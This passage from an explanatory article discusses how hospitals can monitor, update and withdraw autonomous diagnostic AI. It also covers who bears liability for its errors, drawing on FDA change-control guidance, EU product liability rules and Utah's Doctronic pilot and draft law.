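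Alarms on the software's own output are much faster, because they don't require a diagnosis. If coverage is normally 30%, the 50,000 cleared cases come from about 167,000 a year, or 3,200 a week. Chance alone moves weekly coverage by about 0.8 percentage points, so a fall to 27% would stand out within a week. A rise needs investigation just as urgently, because it may mean the software is clearing cases it used to defer. The hospital can also track the spread of scores, the share of images that fail the quality check and the share that come from each scanner.

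These alarms catch some failures better than others. The switch to smartphone photographs, which cut the skin-lesion model's coverage by about two-thirds, would have triggered one at once. The move to a clinic with more disease barely changed coverage, so the change could be hard to distinguish from seasonal variation. Output alarms can therefore supplement audits and linked diagnoses but cannot replace them.

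A hospital also needs to decide in advance when it will withdraw autonomy, because staff who depend on the saved time will be tempted to explain away a bad month. For the example above, it might send every case back to clinicians if any of the following happened:

- Coverage stayed outside an agreed range for two weeks without a known harmless cause.
- Auditors found six or more errors within 12 months.
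- One serious miss had a cause likely to affect other patients, such as a fault in a new scanner.
- Somebody changed the software, a scanner or the image processing without the agreed tests.

The rule should also name a person with the authority to switch the software off, and state what evidence would allow it back on. Switching it off doesn't help patients it has already cleared. If the fault began a month earlier, staff would have about 4,200 cases to reread, on top of the roughly 137 a day that return to the worklist. A hospital that has cut its reading staff to match the software's coverage may be unable to switch it off safely, so it needs some spare reading capacity from the start.

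Utah and Doctronic can each end their agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic must report each month on requests, complaints and agreement rates, and must also report any harm it learns of. However, the agreement sets no numerical threshold at which the state must stop the pilot.

### When an update invalidates the threshold

A confidence threshold applies only to the software version it was set for. Suppose the version in the example clears 30% of 167,000 cases at a threshold of 0.95, with 50 errors. A new version is more accurate overall but also more confident, and clears 40% at the same threshold. If 0.5% of the additional 16,700 cases are errors, the total rises from 50 to about 133 and the error rate among cleared cases doubles. A test of overall accuracy would still show an improvement.

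Raising the threshold until coverage returns to 30% is a reasonable first step, but it may not restore the old error rate, because the new version may clear different patients. Replacing a small component can also shift coverage, as it did in the simulated emergency department.

The safest test is to run the new version silently beside the old one. Cases that the old version defers and the new one would clear are especially useful, because clinicians are reading them anyway. Three months would produce about 4,200 such cases, with about 21 errors, and the hospital would see the problem before any patient was harmed. Cases that both versions clear would still need an audit.

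If every improvement needed a new approval, manufacturers might leave known faults in place. US law therefore lets them agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA when they apply for authorisation. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the manufacturer set out in advance and the original assessment covered.

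For software that closes cases alone, such a plan should treat the model and its threshold as a unit. For example, it could allow retraining on images from new scanners if the manufacturer recalculates the threshold, stays within a fixed limit on missed disease when testing on data it has not used before, and can restore the previous version quickly. The plan cannot turn a triage tool into an autonomous one, because that would change the tool's intended use. It also cannot show how the new version behaves at a particular hospital, so the hospital still needs the review of delegation criteria that Jia and colleagues recommend.

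The Utah agreement is weak on software updates because no clause returns the software to full review after a major change. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update the software's safety settings regularly and to use clinical outcomes to train it. The 250 cases that doctors checked first could therefore come from an older version than the one that eventually acts alone.

### Who answers for an error

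Responsibility is clearest when the system defers a case to a clinician. The clinician who reads it owes the patient the usual standard of care, and the hospital normally answers for its staff. Responsibility is less clear if the software displays an answer, because a patient's lawyer can criticise the clinician for following wrong advice or for rejecting advice that turned out to be right. A record of what the clinician saw on screen, and when, is then important evidence.

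In the autonomous stream, no clinician has made a judgement about the patient, so a claim has to look elsewhere:

| Where the fault lay | Who would most naturally answer for it |
|---|---|
| The software missed disease it should have detected, or its maker overstated its accuracy | Manufacturer |
| The hospital used it on excluded patients, loosened the threshold or ignored an alarm | Hospital |
| An auditor reread the case and overlooked the disease | Auditor and hospital, for that case |
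| Everyone followed sound procedures and the error was within the accepted rate | Possibly nobody, unless the law provides compensation without fault |

Courts have little experience of such cases, and national laws differ. A new EU directive on product liability clarifies the manufacturer's position. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise from their updates. The case in the last row of the table is the hardest. A hospital that accepts an error rate of 0.1% can expect about 50 of its 50,000 cleared patients to get a wrong result each year, and it could set aside money to compensate them.

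Clinicians worry about being blamed for errors they had no chance to detect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A radiologist could end up in this position if a hospital asked them to sign automatic reports in bulk. At 300 reports an hour, they would have 12 seconds for each and would be responsible for the reports without having time to read the scans. In the survey on autonomous prescribing, the US prescribers would accept liability only if the system showed them enough of its reasoning to make their own decision.

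In Utah's renewals, a prescription carries a doctor's name even if that doctor has had no contact with the patient. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The waiver doesn't stop an injured patient from suing.

Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had upheld those terms, a patient harmed by an automatic renewal might have been able to pursue only the named doctor. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's later slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. The acne contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence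 Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from limiting its liability for physical or medical harm in its terms with users. According to Fortune, Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI itself.

Utah may turn these arrangements into a general law. Its draft for the 2027 session, published on 24 November 2026, divides clinical AI into three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed professional decides. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a professional reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review", which the draft defines as a professional evaluating the specific output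 for the specific patient before it reaches the patient.

By that definition, signing 300 unread reports an hour would hardly count as review. A monthly audit wouldn't count either, because it comes after the patient has received the result. The draft would hold the company behind an autonomous system responsible as a healthcare provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. The draft has no bill number yet, and the state is still asking for comments.
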